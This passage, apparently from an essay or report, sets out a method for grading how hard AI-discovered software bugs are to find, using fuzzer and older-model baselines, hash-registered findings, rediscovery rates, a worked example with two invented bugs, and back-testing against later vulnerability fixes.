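3. Run fuzzers and older models on the vulnerable version with a fixed budget. Someone who doesn't know where the bug is should choose the harnesses, seeds and instructions; otherwise the search starts with a hint, as it did in the fuzzing baseline for AIxCC. The models' training cutoffs should fall before the bug became public.
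4. Repeat the runs and report an interval. Leave out the run that first found the bug, because nobody would be grading the bug if that run had failed. List refusals, breakdowns and runs that stopped after finding a different bug separately from ordinary failures.
5. Register the finding with a cryptographic hash, report the bug to the maintainers, and watch for independent rediscovery.
6. Report a range of difficulty for each kind of searcher, and say which searchers nobody has tested.

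A cryptographic hash lets a finder prove when they had the bug without revealing it. The hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Anyone with the text can calculate the same string, but in practice nobody can recover the text from the string. The finder writes a precise description of the bug, adds some random characters so that outsiders can't test guesses, and publishes the hash. After the fix comes out, the finder publishes the full text, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash.

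Registering a description of a bug proves that the finder had it by a certain date, but not that they were the first to find the bug. A dishonest finder could register many guesses and reveal only the correct ones, so the rules should require finders to reveal every text they register.

Rediscovery will seldom determine the grade of a single bug. If the maintainers release a fix after 90 days, RAND's average rate implies only about a 3.5% chance that someone else will disclose the bug before then, so if no one does, that is almost no evidence that the bug is hard to find. An evaluator with 100 registered bugs could expect three or four rediscoveries in the same period, enough to estimate a rough rate.

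A quick rediscovery is more informative if the finders worked independently. Lbath and colleagues mention a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks. Attackers also tried to exploit it before the embargo ended, so an evaluator should watch for attacks as well as reports.

### Two invented bugs

Suppose a new AI model finds two bugs, A and B, and an evaluator follows the procedure with an older model and a fuzzer. Bug A is 20 years old, but no harness has reached it. Bug B is six months old, and fuzzers have spent 50,000 processor hours on inputs that reach its code, equivalent to about 11 processor cores running constantly since the bug appeared. The older model finds A in four of 10 runs and B in none of 200.

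| | Bug A | Bug B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 years | 6 months |
| Fuzzing that reached the code | None | 50,000 processor hours |
| Average fuzzing time needed | Unknown | Probably at least 16,700 processor hours |
| Finds by the older model | 4 of 10 runs | 0 of 200 runs |
| Chance per run, 95% limits | 12% to 74% | At most 1.5% |
| Average number of runs needed | 1.4 to 8 | At least 67 |
| Human hours needed | Unknown | Unknown |

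The evidence other than age suggests that B is harder to find than A, although A lasted 40 times as long. No fuzzer ever had a chance to find A, so its survival isn't evidence that it is hard to fuzz, and the older model finds it in only a few attempts. B has survived a large amount of relevant fuzzing and 200 runs of the same model.

Ten runs on A are enough to show that B is harder for the older model to find. Even if the true chance of finding A in a run is only 12% and the chance of finding B is as high as 1.5%, B is eight times as hard to find. If both bugs had the same chance per run, the probability of all four successes falling among A's 10 runs would be about 1 in 375,000. More runs would mainly make A's grade more precise. For example, 40 successes in 100 runs would narrow the limits to about 30% and 50%.

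The evaluator should also check what the older model did in the failed runs. Suppose it opened the file containing B in only 20 of the 200. The chance of finding B in a run that opens the file could be as high as 14%, enough to overlap with the range for A. B would still be hard to find in a search of the whole program, but perhaps only because the model seldom opens that file. If someone told the model which file to read, it might find B quickly.

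The ranking may not hold for other searchers. Bug A might depend on one exact value that a simple fuzzer would never hit. Bug B might be a mistake in the program's logic that never causes a crash, in which case the 50,000 hours of fuzzing are not evidence that it is hard to find. A fair summary is that B is at least eight times as hard as A for the older model in this setup, and probably hard for the fuzzers that people ran. It is unknown how hard A is for a fuzzer, or how hard either bug is for a person.

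### Testing the grades against later discoveries

Evaluators can test the procedure on an old version of a program whose bugs people found later. They would grade each bug using only the records and tools that existed when that version came out. They would then compare the bugs in pairs and count how often people took longer to find the one with the harder grade. Random grades would be right for about half of the pairs.

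The Windows benchmark offers a partial test of this kind. Kim and colleagues identified 228 vulnerabilities that were present in the December 2025 version and that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. Fixes for 58 of them (25%) blocked attacks that the seven models had written. The models missed the other 170, a number that evaluators of real software can rarely count.

If people find the easy bugs first, the models should have found fewer of the bugs that Microsoft fixed later. Memorisation would produce the same pattern, because the models could recall only the earlier fixes. For the four models with published cutoffs, Kim and colleagues compared fixes released before and after each model's cutoff. The odds that a model had found a bug were 0.92 times as high for the later fixes as for the earlier ones. This is no clear sign of either effect, but the 95% interval runs from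 0.46 to 1.83, so the true odds could be much lower or much higher for the later fixes. The date of a fix is also only a rough guide to when someone found the bug.

Memorisation also limits how far back such a test can go. Using only bugs that became public after the model's training cutoff avoids the problem but leaves a short period to study. If the cutoff is April 2026, a test in November covers only seven months of discoveries. That is too short to show whether the procedure can identify bugs that would stay undiscovered for decades. Open-weight models allow a longer test because anyone can keep a copy. In 2031, evaluators could run a 2026 model on 2026 software and compare its results with five years of discoveries that can't have been in its training data.

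Even then, the test would include discovery dates only for bugs that someone had found. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and people find 30 of them in five years. An evaluator who somehow knew about all 100 could compare the 30 with each other and check whether they had easier grades than the other 70. But nobody would know in what order people would eventually find those 70. Pairs among the 70 make up 2,415 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so almost half of the ranking, the part with the hardest bugs, would remain untested. In practice, the evaluator would not even know about most of the 70.

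Missing records of human effort can also make a correct grade look wrong. If a large team happened to audit a file, it may have found a hard bug there within a year, and the early discovery would count as an error in the procedure's grade. The release of a new model can distort discovery dates in the same way. Evaluators could reduce this problem by paying several reviewers to search the same old files and recording their hours, including the hours in which they found nothing. Such a trial would cover few bugs, but it would compare the grades with search effort instead of discovery dates.
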